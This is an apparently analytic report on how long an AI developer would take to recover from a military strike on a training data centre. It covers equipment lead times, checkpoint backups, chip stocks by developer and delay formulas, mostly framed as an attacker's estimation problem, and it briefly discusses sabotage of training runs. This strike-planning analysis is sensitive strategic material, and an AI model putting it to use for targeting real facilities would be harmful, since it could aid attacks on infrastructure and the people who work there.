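The United States could use the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, to speed repairs, but some of its powers would help sooner than others. In April 2026 President Trump issued a *Presidential Determination Pursuant to Section 303 of the Defense Production Act* on grid equipment. Section 303 allows the government to buy equipment, promise future purchases and fund new production, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Trump's DPA Play*. Days later, ENR's *Trump Taps Defense Production Act to Address Grid Equipment, Energy Project Bottlenecks* noted that the energy department had yet to name projects or funding. New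 factories would do little for a site that needs a transformer this year. Other provisions let the government put chosen customers ahead of others for scarce parts, which could help at once. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that such orders could backfire in a fast-moving industry, but a government may accept that risk after a strike on one of its data centres.

### What lengthens a repair

An owner who expects a second strike has good reason to delay repairs. If it has only one replacement for a part that takes two years to make, it may keep that part in a warehouse until the fighting stops or air defences arrive. Workers may also stay away. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that some developers in the Middle East changed their rules on in-person work during the war with Iran, and that the war disrupted the Emirati ports of Jebel Ali and Fujairah, through which construction materials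 arrive. They model how a war might affect the economics of building in the UAE, assuming a six-month construction delay in one scenario and a one-year delay in another, but concede that good data is scarce.

Problems with insurance and financing can also delay the work. Many commercial insurance policies exclude war damage, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of war cover in the Gulf rose nineteenfold, to $5 million for every $100 million insured. The London developer Pure Data Centre Group paused all its Middle East investments after an Iranian missile or drone damaged one of its facilities, according to Developments Today's *Physical risk is intruding on the AI infrastructure boom*. Its chief executive said that nobody would commit new capital at scale until things settled down. Other builders have continued work on the major Gulf projects. A government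 that pays for the repair itself doesn't need insurers or investors, so such delays are much more likely at a commercial site than at a state programme.

Ordinary shortages continue in wartime and may get worse. According to JLL, more than half of data centre projects in 2025 ran at least three months late, even though their owners had ordered early and were not under attack. If a strike damages several sites at once, their owners will compete for the same spare parts and engineers, so repair times estimated for each site separately will be too short.

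Even a rich and experienced commercial owner can be slow to recover. Amazon's Gulf regions are still disrupted more than eight months after the first drones hit.

### A range an analyst could defend

For a US training site that needs new power and cooling equipment but has a usable building, on site or nearby, defensible estimates of the time to resume work range from about four months to about 30. Four months matches the pace of Colossus 1 and requires the owner to have the equipment within reach, use temporary power and face no serious permit delays. Thirty months applies to an owner who orders replacements through normal channels and waits for them. It is roughly equal to both the average transformer wait in 2025 and the cautious estimate by Phillips-Robins and colleagues for a new grid-powered site. An owner who has to buy some equipment but can generate power on site would probably need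 13 to 18 months.

The upper end should be lower for a site in China, at around two years. Huawei's buildings took about that long with no sign of an emergency, and Chinese transformers seem to arrive sooner. The lower end could be the same as in the United States, although no public Chinese case shows this.

These ranges apply to serious damage and assume that the owner wants to restore the site and can work there safely. The site might restart within weeks if the strike only cut the power and soaked some halls. If the war continues, the owner may never repair it.

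The estimate depends most on whether the owner can get the equipment with the longest delivery times without joining the queue, which can change the estimate by two years or more. By comparison, on-site power saved about a year in the US construction records, and the harsher war scenario for the UAE adds a year. Satellite images of the damage can't show whether the owner has spare equipment, because it may be in a warehouse in another province or on order for a data centre that the owner has not yet announced.

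## What survives in copies: checkpoints, code and staff

A developer can send a copy of an unfinished training run to another city within an hour, which it can't do with an electrical transformer or a cooling plant. If it did so shortly before a strike, the run can continue on other machines from nearly where it stopped, however badly the site has burnt.

### What a run needs in order to continue

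To resume a training run properly, a lab needs the optimizer state as well as the weights. Most large runs adjust their weights with an algorithm from the Adam family, which keeps two running averages for every weight, one of recent corrections and one of their squares, and uses both to calculate how far to move the weight at the next step. These averages make up most of the optimizer state. A run that restarts without this state can show large spikes or noisy updates, according to *LLMTailor* (2026), and *DataStates-LLM* (2026) treats it as essential to a successful restart.

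The optimizer state makes a checkpoint several times as large as the model. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *TierCheck*, count 14 bytes for each parameter, meaning each of the numbers that make up the weights. The chips calculate with a 16-bit copy of the parameter, which takes 2 bytes. The optimizer adds a more precise 32-bit copy and the two averages, at 4 bytes each. For a run with one trillion parameters,

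checkpoint size = 1,000,000,000,000 × 14 bytes = 14 terabytes

Other sources give similar figures. *LLMTailor* puts a checkpoint at at least seven times the size of the 16-bit model, which again comes to 14 bytes per parameter. *CVM-Store* (2026) uses a 105-gigabyte checkpoint for an 8-billion-parameter model, or about 13 bytes per parameter. *BootSeer* (2025) gives 400 gigabytes for a 25-billion-parameter model, or 16 bytes per parameter. A reasonable range for a trillion-parameter model is 13 to 16 terabytes, though the total will differ with other number formats or another optimizer.

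A 100-gigabit network link carries 12.5 gigabytes a second, so it can copy a 14-terabyte checkpoint in roughly 19 minutes. Real transfers are often slower than the link's rated speed. At a fifth of that speed, the copy would take a little over an hour and a half. The checkpoint also fits on one large hard drive.

The developer also needs the training data and a tiny record of how much of it the run has used. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta's software writes this record to a file at every step, so that a group of machines that fails can resume without skipping or repeating data. The training data is larger than the checkpoint. Reflection, an American AI company, trained its Beam model on 23.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). At 4 bytes per token,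 that is about 95 terabytes, which the same link could copy in a little over two hours. The developer can copy most of the data before the run begins. Images and video would take up far more space.

The second site can have a different number of chips from the first. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes WeChat-YATT, a system whose checkpoints and data records let a training run resume on a cluster of a different size.

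### Why developers save so often

Developers save checkpoints during training because their machines often fail. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training its leading models of that year, reports 466 interruptions in 54 days. Of these, 419 were unexpected, or about one every 3.1 hours.

A save can pause the run for a short time, so saving too often wastes computing time. If the developer saves too rarely, it has to repeat more work after each failure. On average a failure comes halfway between two saves and costs half an interval, so

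share of time lost = save time ÷ interval + interval ÷ (2 × mean time between failures)

The total is smallest when the two terms are equal, which gives what engineers call the Young–Daly rule:

best interval = √(2 × save time × mean time between failures)

In 1974, John Young derived a formula for the best interval between checkpoints, and engineers have used it ever since, according to *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). During Llama 3's training, unexpected failures occurred every 186 minutes on average. If each save had paused the run for half a minute (an assumption for illustration), the best interval would have been √(2 × 0.5 × 186), or about 14 minutes. A typical failure would then have erased about seven minutes of work, and restarting would have taken additional time.

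Developers of recent models use the same reasoning. *Every Activation Boosted* (2025) derives an equivalent formula and reports that the developers of Ling-1T, a Chinese model with one trillion parameters, saved it every 48 minutes. The engineers who trained Apertus, a Swiss model, used the Young–Daly rule in deciding to save the model every 250 steps, according to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026).

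Actual intervals can be much longer than the formula suggests. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) analyses a South Korean training run on a cluster of 504 chips, where each checkpoint was about 1.3 terabytes. Saving a checkpoint took about 18 seconds and failures came every 56 hours on average, so the formula gave an interval of 45 minutes, but for most of the run the operators saved every two hours and 13 minutes. When a session ended abnormally, they lost just under an hour of work on average.

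Larger clusters fail more often, and Salpekar and colleagues report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 chips. Meta's software writes the full state to remote storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds, so saves are about 33 minutes apart. Although failures are more frequent than saves, the run rarely needs the stored copy, because Meta divides the cluster into 10 to 20 groups that each hold the whole state in memory. A group that fails can fetch the latest state from a healthy group while the others continue.

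Meta's Llama 3 training run stopped unexpectedly about eight times a day and still spent more than 90 per cent of its time training, so an interruption in itself is routine. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) warns that even the slightest disruption to an AI data centre can have long-term consequences for training, which is hard to reconcile with those figures. A strike can, however, do lasting harm by taking away the machines.

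### Copies on the campus and copies elsewhere

A recent checkpoint is no help after a strike if the only copy was destroyed with the building. *Fire-Flyer AI-HPC* (2024) reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek typically saved a checkpoint every five minutes to its cluster's own file system, so it lost at most five minutes of progress in an ordinary hardware failure. If the whole cluster had been destroyed, DeepSeek would have lost the entire run unless it had copies elsewhere. *FlashNext-RL* (2026) describes engineers who save to a disk inside the training server because it is quick, and accept that they will lose the checkpoint if they have to replace the server.

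Most technical work on checkpoints deals with failures much smaller than an airstrike. Han and colleagues sort failures into three classes (software faults, the loss of a server and the loss of a rack) and design a copy to survive each. The table adds a fourth class, the loss of a campus.

| Where the copy is | Loss of one server | Loss of a rack | Loss of the campus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory or disk of the same server | gone | gone | gone |
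| Another server in the same rack | survives | gone | gone |
| Shared storage on the campus | survives | survives | gone |
| Storage in another city | survives | survives | survives |

In this literature, "remote" storage usually means storage outside the training servers, and it may be in the next room, so an analyst can easily misjudge how far away a developer's "remote" copies are. Han and colleagues' examples include Lustre and Ceph, storage systems that operators often install beside the machines that use them, as well as Amazon's S3 cloud service. Meta's 10 to 20 groups are spread over several data centre buildings, so the run could survive the loss of one building with almost no lost work. But the buildings are near one another, and an attack on all of them could destroy every copy in memory.

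Better protection against everyday failures can reduce the need for distant copies. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, can save a checkpoint at every training step because its software stores the backups on other machines in the same cluster (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance*). The design is partly meant to avoid fetching checkpoints from remote storage, which is slow. ByteDance may well send occasional copies further away too, but saving at every step isn't evidence that it does.

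*K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, gives the clearest public account of copying checkpoints off the cluster. The developers save a checkpoint about every 250 steps, and a scheduled job uploads completed checkpoints to S3 in case the cluster's own file system fails. Pre-training the largest model took about 450,000 steps. If the latest upload were 250 steps old, the developers would have to repeat less than 0.1 per cent of that work.

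Even an upload to S3 helps only if the data goes to a distant region, as AWS's customers in Bahrain found.

The largest closed developers appear to have published no comparable account of where they keep copies of an unfinished run or how often they send new ones. This is only weak evidence that they have no such copies, since a company that fears theft or attack has good reason to keep the location of its backups secret.

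Cost is unlikely to stop developers from storing checkpoints in more than one region. Jones (2026), in *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war*, quotes Murat Kantarcioglu, a computer scientist at Virginia Tech, who says that storing copies in different regions is the cheapest way to protect data, but that companies often keep their copies in one region because transfers within it cost less. For a developer that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, the cost of sending 14 terabytes a day is trivial. Fear of theft is a better reason to limit copies. Anyone who steals a checkpoint has the model, so a developer may restrict how many copies exist and which sites can hold them.

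The weights of finished models are probably safer than those of a model still in training. *HACO* (2026) collects public evidence that companies already serve models from several regions at once. Amazon Bedrock, for example, can route a user's request to AWS regions around the world. Each region needs its own copy of the weights, so a strike on one campus would not destroy a model served this way. These copies usually lack the optimizer state and don't include the run in progress, but the developer could use them to build a successor. A secret programme that has released no models doesn't have these copies.

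### Code and the people who run it

The code for a training run is small, and engineers normally keep it in a shared system that stores every version, with copies on their own computers. A developer that loses a campus is therefore unlikely to lose its code. It is more likely to have trouble matching the right version to the checkpoint, because engineers keep changing the code during a run that lasts months, as Wan and colleagues explain. Over three months, ByteDance recorded 9,582 manual restarts across its training jobs, mainly so that engineers could change the code or test new settings.

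A backup can also omit files that nobody misses until they are needed. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) describes training a small Tamil model on a rented machine. Its developers automatically copied the checkpoints elsewhere, but for most of the run the logs and measurements existed only on that machine. Without those records, the developers could still have continued training, but they would have had less to compare with if the resumed run behaved oddly.

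Starting a run on unfamiliar machines is difficult even with a complete checkpoint. When the South Korean team first scaled up to 60 servers, loading the data took more than eight hours instead of minutes, although earlier trials on a few servers had gone well. Five organisations, including the model's developer, the cloud operator and the storage company, ran the cluster. Their engineers had to compare measurements from every part of the system before they found that thousands of small, scattered reads were overwhelming the storage. After they fixed this, loading took less than eight minutes.

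The same team also had trouble restarting later, even though the site was undamaged and the staff knew it well. Over 73 days, engineers started 104 sessions by hand, of which only 13 reached training. The software also retried automatically after failures, and four of its 12 series of attempts succeeded. In one case, the retries failed for hours because staff had replaced faulty hardware without renewing its software licences, so the run could not assemble all 60 servers.

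Some faults are even harder to find because a chip can return wrong results without reporting an error, and the model then gets worse for no obvious reason. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions of this and similar kinds to seven machines, and the investigations took from several hours to several days. A developer with a surviving checkpoint but inexperienced engineers might spend weeks on problems that Meta's staff would solve in a day.

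There seems to be no public study of how much a training programme slows when it loses experienced people. Researchers and software engineers can do most of their work from an office in another city, so many would probably survive a strike on the data centre, but the technicians who replace parts have to be on site. In the South Korean case, no single organisation had all the necessary knowledge, so losing one building could not have removed all of it. But the developer would still have needed help from its suppliers, including the American chip company Nvidia, and in a war a foreign supplier might be unable or unwilling to help.

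### The Daejeon fire

A well-resourced organisation can fail to make a cheap second copy of something it depends on, as the South Korean government did. On 26 September 2025, a battery fire broke out at the National Information Resources Service in Daejeon, which houses many of the government's computer systems. No attack was involved. TechRadar's *South Korean government learns it needs a backup the hard way* reports that 384 battery packs burnt, which took down 96 systems. The wider shutdown halted 647 government services, according to BEST Magazine's *south korea data centre fire halts 647 government services*.

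One of the 96 was G-Drive, where civil servants kept their working files. It held 858 terabytes and had no backup. An interior ministry source told reporters that it was too large to back up. Yet a 100-gigabit link could have copied it in about 19 hours, and later backups would have needed to copy only the changes. The technology was ordinary, so the obstacle must have been money or priorities.

The other 95 systems had backup data, but that was not enough to keep them running. Asia Business Daily's *NIRS Daejeon Headquarters* found that none of the 96 had servers elsewhere ready to take over. Officials had claimed that more than 60 per cent of systems had daily backups, and an outsider who relied on that claim would have expected a much faster recovery.

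Some systems took much longer to restore than others. Lee (2025) reported in *Recovery from South Korean data centre fire to take longer than expected* that, three days after the fire, the government estimated it would need up to a month to recover all 96 systems. On 2 October, the government said it was adding staff and money to speed up the work, but that G-Drive would be difficult to recover because it had no backup, according to Asia Business Daily's *We Will Accelerate Recovery*. Extra engineers could help reinstall systems from backups, but they had no copy from which to rebuild G-Drive's lost files.

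South Korea's government completed a backup data centre in Gongju in 2023, but it had not yet opened. Asia Business Daily's *Gongju Center, Intended as Backup for Daejeon National Information Resources* reports that the centre could not have helped with the recovery even if it had opened on time, because it had no disaster-recovery system. A satellite image would have shown a finished data centre without revealing that this system was missing.

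An AI developer is less likely to make the same mistake. Its machines fail so often that it reloads checkpoints every few days or even every few hours, so it soon notices if they don't work. But it reloads them from storage near the cluster, and it may never have tried to restart a run from the distant copy. Data centre operators in general have had few real opportunities to practise switching to another site, according to Bloomberg Government.

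### What to assume about backups nobody can see

An attacker has almost no way to prove that a backup does not exist. A fourteen-terabyte backup can sit on one drive in an office or among millions of other files in a commercial cloud, and neither looks unusual from outside. If the developer learns of a likely strike an hour beforehand, it can also send the latest checkpoint over a fast link, whereas a state that wants to save its enriched uranium has to load it onto lorries.

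The attacker should therefore assume that a complete checkpoint less than a day old survives elsewhere, along with the code and enough staff to use both. But the staff may not be able to restart the run the next morning, because the South Korean team often failed to do so even on a cluster it knew.

There is still some chance that the developer has no distant copy, and a rough calculation shows how much weight to give it. Suppose the run is 60 days old. The attacker gives a 90 per cent chance that the surviving copy is one day old, an 8 per cent chance that it is a week old and a 2 per cent chance that there is none. These probabilities are invented for illustration. The expected loss is then

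0.90 × 1 + 0.08 × 7 + 0.02 × 60 ≈ 2.7 days of training

Nearly half of that average comes from the 2 per cent chance of losing everything. The average makes the strike look more reliable than it is. In 98 cases out of 100 the developer loses a week of work or less, so an attacker that needs to destroy a month of progress would succeed in only two.

Analysts could justify a different assumption with specific evidence, such as an intercepted message in which engineers say that uploads to the second site had been failing for weeks. A long silence from the developer would not be enough, because a developer with a good backup but no free chips would be just as quiet as one that had lost everything.

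## Replacement chips and spare capacity elsewhere

A developer whose checkpoint has survived still needs chips to continue the training run. It may salvage some from the struck site, take others out of storage, wait for new deliveries, use its other data centres or rent from someone else. It can also stop serving some of its customers and use the freed chips for research. To estimate how much of the lost capacity these measures could replace, an attacker needs to know how many chips exist, who uses them and for what.

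### Where replacement chips could come from

Chips in halls that escaped the fire may need only cleaning and testing. If the building will have no power for a year, the developer can move them to another one, but that is a big job. One of Nvidia's large systems holds 72 chips in a rack, so 100,000 chips fill about 1,400 racks. The new building also needs enough power and the right kind of cooling. There seems to be no public figure for the share of chips that survive a data centre fire. If the leaked count of 19 racks at Amazon's Dubai facility was complete, a strike can close a site for months and leave most of its machines intact.

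Manufacturers have also sold many chips that nobody has switched on yet. Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a three-month lag between a chip's sale and its deployment. The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. At that rate, the latest quarter accounts for about a fifth of all the computing power sold so far, so perhaps a fifth of the world's AI compute is in transit, at a server assembler or in an unfinished hall at any moment. Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that if developers commit to fixed delivery dates, chips could sit in warehouses for lack of electricity. Manufacturers' unsold stock is additional, since Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* excludes it from its headline figures.

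New deliveries are large compared with any single loss. Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s (the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024) that would have the same rated top speed. It estimates that in the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of the TPU chips it supplies to Google, or 2 million H100-equivalents. At that rate, Broadcom alone delivers 100,000 H100-equivalents every four or five days. But those chips already had a buyer, so a developer that wants them has to outbid someone or persuade a government to redirect them.

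OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all the capacity they use from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. If a strike destroys a rented site, the developer loses no chips of its own, and the cloud company may be able to offer others. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimates. Developers can also rent from competitors. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google.

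Little of this capacity is idle. Epoch AI estimates that idle time and maintenance hold the average power consumption of large AI data centres to 60 to 80 per cent of capacity. The difference isn't a supply of spare chips, since a machine under repair or waiting an hour for its next job can't take over a training run. The developer can usually rent chips quickly only if another customer gives them up.

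Renting abroad adds a political risk. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) catalogues 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States. American companies operate 48 per cent of them by investment value, and 56 per cent of those with reported AI uses. An American developer could therefore rent from familiar firms in many countries. Epoch AI explains that current US export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent cloud capacity outside China, subject to restrictions on end use and sanctions screening. But in a war with the United States, those customers could lose access overnight to any site with an American operator. The operator figures are only a rough guide to who could cut off whom, because Richardson and colleagues stopped collecting data in 2024 and could not identify an operator for 36 per cent of the value.

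### How many chips there are

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts China's share of the AI compute sold since 2022 at about 10 per cent, and its estimate of smuggling implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If both figures are right, the world had very roughly 20 million. Epoch AI bases its sales figures on company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Most of the 90 per cent ranges in its *AI Chip Sales* extend by a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central figure. The estimates are firmest for Nvidia and weakest for Amazon's Trainium chips.

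Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has the best public figures on individual developers' compute. It covers all the compute, including rented compute, that five American developers used for research, training and serving customers in December 2025.

| Developer | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
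| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the world total. Others held most of the rest, which a developer could use only by renting it or with a government's help. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because outsiders don't know how their parent companies divide chips between the AI laboratory and other uses.

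These totals go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had 103,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million a year after that. Suppose a developer whose chip stock is growing fourfold a year loses 40 per cent of it in a strike, but receives all later deliveries as planned. It regains its old total in about three months. A year after the strike it has 3.6 times its old stock, instead of four times. An attacker who compares the stock with its level just before the strike would conclude that the developer had recovered after three months, although it still has fewer chips than it would have had without the strike.

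The largest sites each hold a small share of the world's AI chips but can hold much of one developer's. Epoch AI estimates that in late December 2025 the largest site had about 470,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 2 per cent of the world total. That was about 40 per cent of the compute of the developer that used it, with a range of 27 to 56 per cent because the developer's total is uncertain. By late 2026 the largest site had grown to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents. The five largest sites had 28 per cent of the power capacity of the 99 sites that Epoch AI tracks. Those 99 sites together hold an estimated 46 per cent of the world's AI compute, with a 90 per cent range of 30 to 79 per cent. If power capacity is roughly proportional to compute, the top five have about 13 per cent of the world total, with a range of roughly 8 to 22 per cent.

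The estimate for a single site can also be well off. Epoch AI usually estimates the power of the machines inside from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images, then estimates the number of chips from the power. It believes its power figure is within a factor of 1.4 of the truth 80 per cent of the time. The second step adds further error because Epoch AI often has to infer the type of chip from what the owner was buying a few months earlier. Its *AI data centers updates* records that on 28 October 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate for one well-documented American site by half, from 509,000 H100-equivalents to 764,000.

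### Why the figures for China are weaker

Epoch AI estimates from customs records that about 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States. It puts China's share at 10 per cent, including chips made there, but this figure is much less certain because many of the chips arrived illegally. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025. The central estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of the country's total.

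The other 1.3 million or so arrived legally or were made in China. Even if that number were exact, uncertainty about smuggling would put the total anywhere between 1.6 million and 2.9 million. Analysts have to infer the number of smuggled chips from indictments, news reports and gaps in trade statistics. For example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

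It's even harder to say where the chips are. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures for Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because coverage is limited and the sector is opaque, and it leaves China out of its chart of planned expansion. Richardson and colleagues note that some countries deliberately under-report their computing projects, leaving gaps that are worst for China. In October 2026 Epoch AI changed the listed owner of the chips at one site in Inner Mongolia from the data centre company VNET to "ByteDance (speculative)". Epoch's table covers five developers, none of them Chinese, so an attacker who wanted the same kind of figure for a Chinese developer would have to rely on secret intelligence.

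China would probably find it harder to replace lost chips from new production. Huawei, its leading maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, by Epoch AI's estimate, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it has no access to foreign memory chips. A change in US export policy could affect China's supply of chips far more than anything Huawei does. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) calculates that three million Nvidia H200 chips exported to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce at home until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so those exports would more than double the 2 million estimated above.

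### Moving chips from customers to research

The fastest replacement may be chips that the developer already runs for its customers. Suppose a developer has 250,000 identical chips. One site has 100,000 of them, all used for research. Elsewhere, the developer uses 50,000 for research and 100,000 to answer customers' requests. A strike destroys the large research site.

| | Research | Customers | Total |
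|---|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 150,000 | 100,000 | 250,000 |
| Just after the strike | 50,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| After moving the customer chips | 150,000 | 0 | 150,000 |

The developer has lost 40 per cent of its chips but has as many for research as before the strike. It could do most of this reallocation by loading different software onto the machines, without moving any hardware.

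A developer loses revenue when it moves chips from customers to research. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a 100-megawatt data centre with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. They also report that 100,000 such chips at Abilene needed more than 200 megawatts, so the customer chips in the example might be earning around $400 million a month. A commercial developer would probably not give all of that up. It could move half of the chips, which would bring research back to 100,000, and serve the remaining customers with a smaller model or stricter limits on use. Lost revenue can also slow later research, because the developer has less money to buy or rent more chips. A government that wanted the model badly enough could cover the loss.

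Real developers use enough compute to serve customers that they could make such a move. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its 2025 compute about evenly between research and customers, compared with a customers' share of 40 per cent in the example.

### Why scattered chips do less work

In the example, the developer has as many research chips as before the strike, but the interrupted training run may still finish late. Suppose the run used all 100,000 chips at the struck site and had 30 days to go. The 50,000 surviving research chips are in one cluster, while the customer chips are spread over ten sites of 10,000 each. If the developer continues the run on the 50,000, the remaining work takes 60 days, and the run finishes a month late.

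The customer chips are still useful in that month. Most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than final training runs, and Epoch AI sees the same pattern at other developers. Many experiments fit on a small cluster, so the ten sites can take over the work of the 50,000 chips and free those chips for the run.

The ten sites would have trouble joining the run itself because of how much data the chips must exchange. A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so a group of chips shares it and exchanges intermediate results many times within each training step, which requires the very fast links inside a single cluster. Several of these groups work on different data, each with its own copy of the model. At the end of the step, they average their corrections to the weights to keep the copies identical.

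Only the averaging can reasonably take place over long distances, and even that is slow on an ordinary link. With one trillion weights and 2 bytes for each correction, every site has to send 2 terabytes per step. A 100-gigabit link takes 160 seconds to carry that, while a step on Meta's large cluster takes about 20 seconds. If the chips have to wait for the exchange,

share of time spent calculating = 20 ÷ (20 + 160) ≈ 11 per cent

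A company with its own fibre can use many links at once. With 40 links, the exchange takes 4 seconds and the share of time spent calculating rises to 83 per cent. Alternatively, the sites can work separately and average their corrections only every 100 steps. They then calculate for 2,000 seconds and wait for 160, which raises the share to 93 per cent. But the copies of the model drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more steps to reach the same quality. The share can therefore overstate how fast the model is learning.

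China activated a computing network, the Future Network Test Facility, in December 2025. According to *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, a blog post by the infrastructure company Introl, it connects 40 cities and is said to achieve 98 per cent of the efficiency of a single data centre. Nobody has independently verified that figure. It also describes the network and does not establish that anyone has trained a frontier-size model across those cities at that efficiency.

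American companies have come closer to that size. Google trained Gemini Ultra, its largest model of 2023, on chips in several data centres. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that it had connected its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models together. Epoch AI estimates that the two sites together had well over a million H100-equivalents by mid-2026, which is more than enough for a frontier model. But the link's existence doesn't show how much speed a training run loses across it. Open experiments on borrowed machines have been far smaller. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion parameters on up to 112 chips across three continents, and kept them busy 83 to 96 per cent of the time.

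Frontier-scale training across distant sites therefore looks feasible for a company that prepared for it with dedicated fibre and tested software. It is much less likely to work for a developer that has to assemble ten unconnected sites in the weeks after a strike. Even buildings that Epoch AI counts as one data centre may not be suitable, because it groups buildings that are close together whether or not a network connects them.

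### What an attacker would need to know

A national total of chips is of little use for judging how quickly one developer can recover. The attacker needs to know how many chips the developer has at each surviving site, what type they are, what they are being used for now and how fast the links between them are. It also needs to know about chips in storage, orders due in the next few months and the terms on which the developer can rent more. And it has to judge whether the government would take chips from other companies and pool them. The developer's own managers may not know all of this on the day of the strike.

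A modest error in the stock can cause a very large one in the setback. Suppose the invented developer needed another six months with its 150,000 research chips to finish a model, which is 900,000 chip-months of work. Assume that the work can go ahead on any of its chips and that no new ones arrive. Then

setback = 900,000 ÷ chips available for research after the strike − 6 months

The attacker estimates that 100,000 chips will be available, made up of the 50,000 surviving research chips and half of the chips that serve customers. The table compares the result for this estimate with the results if the true number is 50% lower or 50% higher.

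| Chips available for research | Time to finish | Setback |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 18 months | 12 months |
| 100,000 (the attacker's estimate) | 9 months | 3 months |
| 150,000 | 6 months | none |

The attacker expects to delay the developer by three months, but the actual delay may be a year or nothing. It could exceed the estimate by more than it could fall short because the time needed is inversely proportional to the number of chips, so each lost chip adds more time when fewer remain. New deliveries would shorten the longest delay most, since the developer would not have to work with 50,000 chips for the whole 18 months.

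An estimate based on public data could well be off by half. The top of Epoch AI's range for Google DeepMind is 61 per cent above its central estimate, and the bottom of its range for Meta is 39 per cent below. Good intelligence could narrow those ranges considerably. But the invented developer would also have 50,000 chips if it moved none of its customer chips, and 150,000 if it moved all of them. An attacker with a perfect inventory would still have to predict how many the developer would move, which the developer might not decide until after the strike.

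## Turning losses into an estimate of delay

After estimating what burnt, which copies survived and how many chips the developer can still use, an attacker has to convert those estimates into a length of delay. Simple arithmetic is enough for a single training run, but estimating the delay to a whole programme also requires a model of how many chips the developer would have added over time without the attack.

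### One training run

Take again the 90-day run that a strike stops on day 60, with a second site of half the capacity ready 21 days later. With all work counted in days at the original site,

delay = preparation time + (remaining work + repeated work) ÷ relative speed − remaining work

If the latest surviving copy is six hours old, the developer has to repeat a quarter of a day:

delay = 21 + (30 + 0.25) ÷ 0.5 − 30 = 51.5 days

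If no copy survived, it has to repeat all 60 days:

delay = 21 + (30 + 60) ÷ 0.5 − 30 = 171 days

The building is equally damaged in both cases. Losing a file that no satellite could have photographed more than triples the setback.

The speed of the second site matters about as much as the copy. The table gives how many days late the run finishes.

| Speed of the second site | Copy six hours old | No copy |
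|---|---|---|
| Twice the original | 6 | 36 |
| Same as the original | 21 | 81 |
| Half the original | 52 | 171 |
| A quarter of the original | 112 | 351 |

An analyst who knew only that the developer had a second site would have to allow for a delay of anywhere from a week to nearly a year.

The gap between the two columns widens as the run goes on, because the developer has more work to repeat without a copy and less left to finish with one. If the strike came on day 85 and the second site had half the capacity, the run would end 26.5 days late with a copy and 196 days late without one.

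At the half-speed site, the delay is 53 days with a day-old backup, 65 days with a week-old one and 171 days with none. Using the invented odds from earlier for these three cases (90, 8 and 2 per cent), the average delay is 56 days.

The developer may also have a recent copy that it doesn't trust. *Refining MAIM* (2025), which David Abecassis wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), considers sabotage that corrupts a run without stopping it. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice, though perhaps not at once, and could go back to the last version they believed was sound. If the last trusted copy in the example were 20 days old, the run would end 91 days late. Delaney adds that an attacker could merely claim to have planted malicious code, and a government might then hesitate to use the model for anything sensitive.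 The state would then have lost what it wanted from the run, even if the run finished on time.

New chips shorten all these delays. If deliveries double the second site's capacity 30 days after the run restarts, the delay falls from 51.5 days to about 36 with the copy, and from 171 to 96 without it.

Whatever the second site was doing before loses 81.5 days in the original example, 21 of them to preparation and 60.5 to the run.

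### The whole programme

For a programme with many runs, it is easier to follow the total stock of chips. Let the stock grow 2.5-fold a year, which is about how fast the computing power of newly sold AI chips has been growing. A strike destroys a share f of the stock once, and every later delivery arrives on schedule. If C is the stock on the day of the strike and t is the number of years since then,

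baseline stock = C × e^(gt)

stock after the strike = C × e^(gt) − f × C

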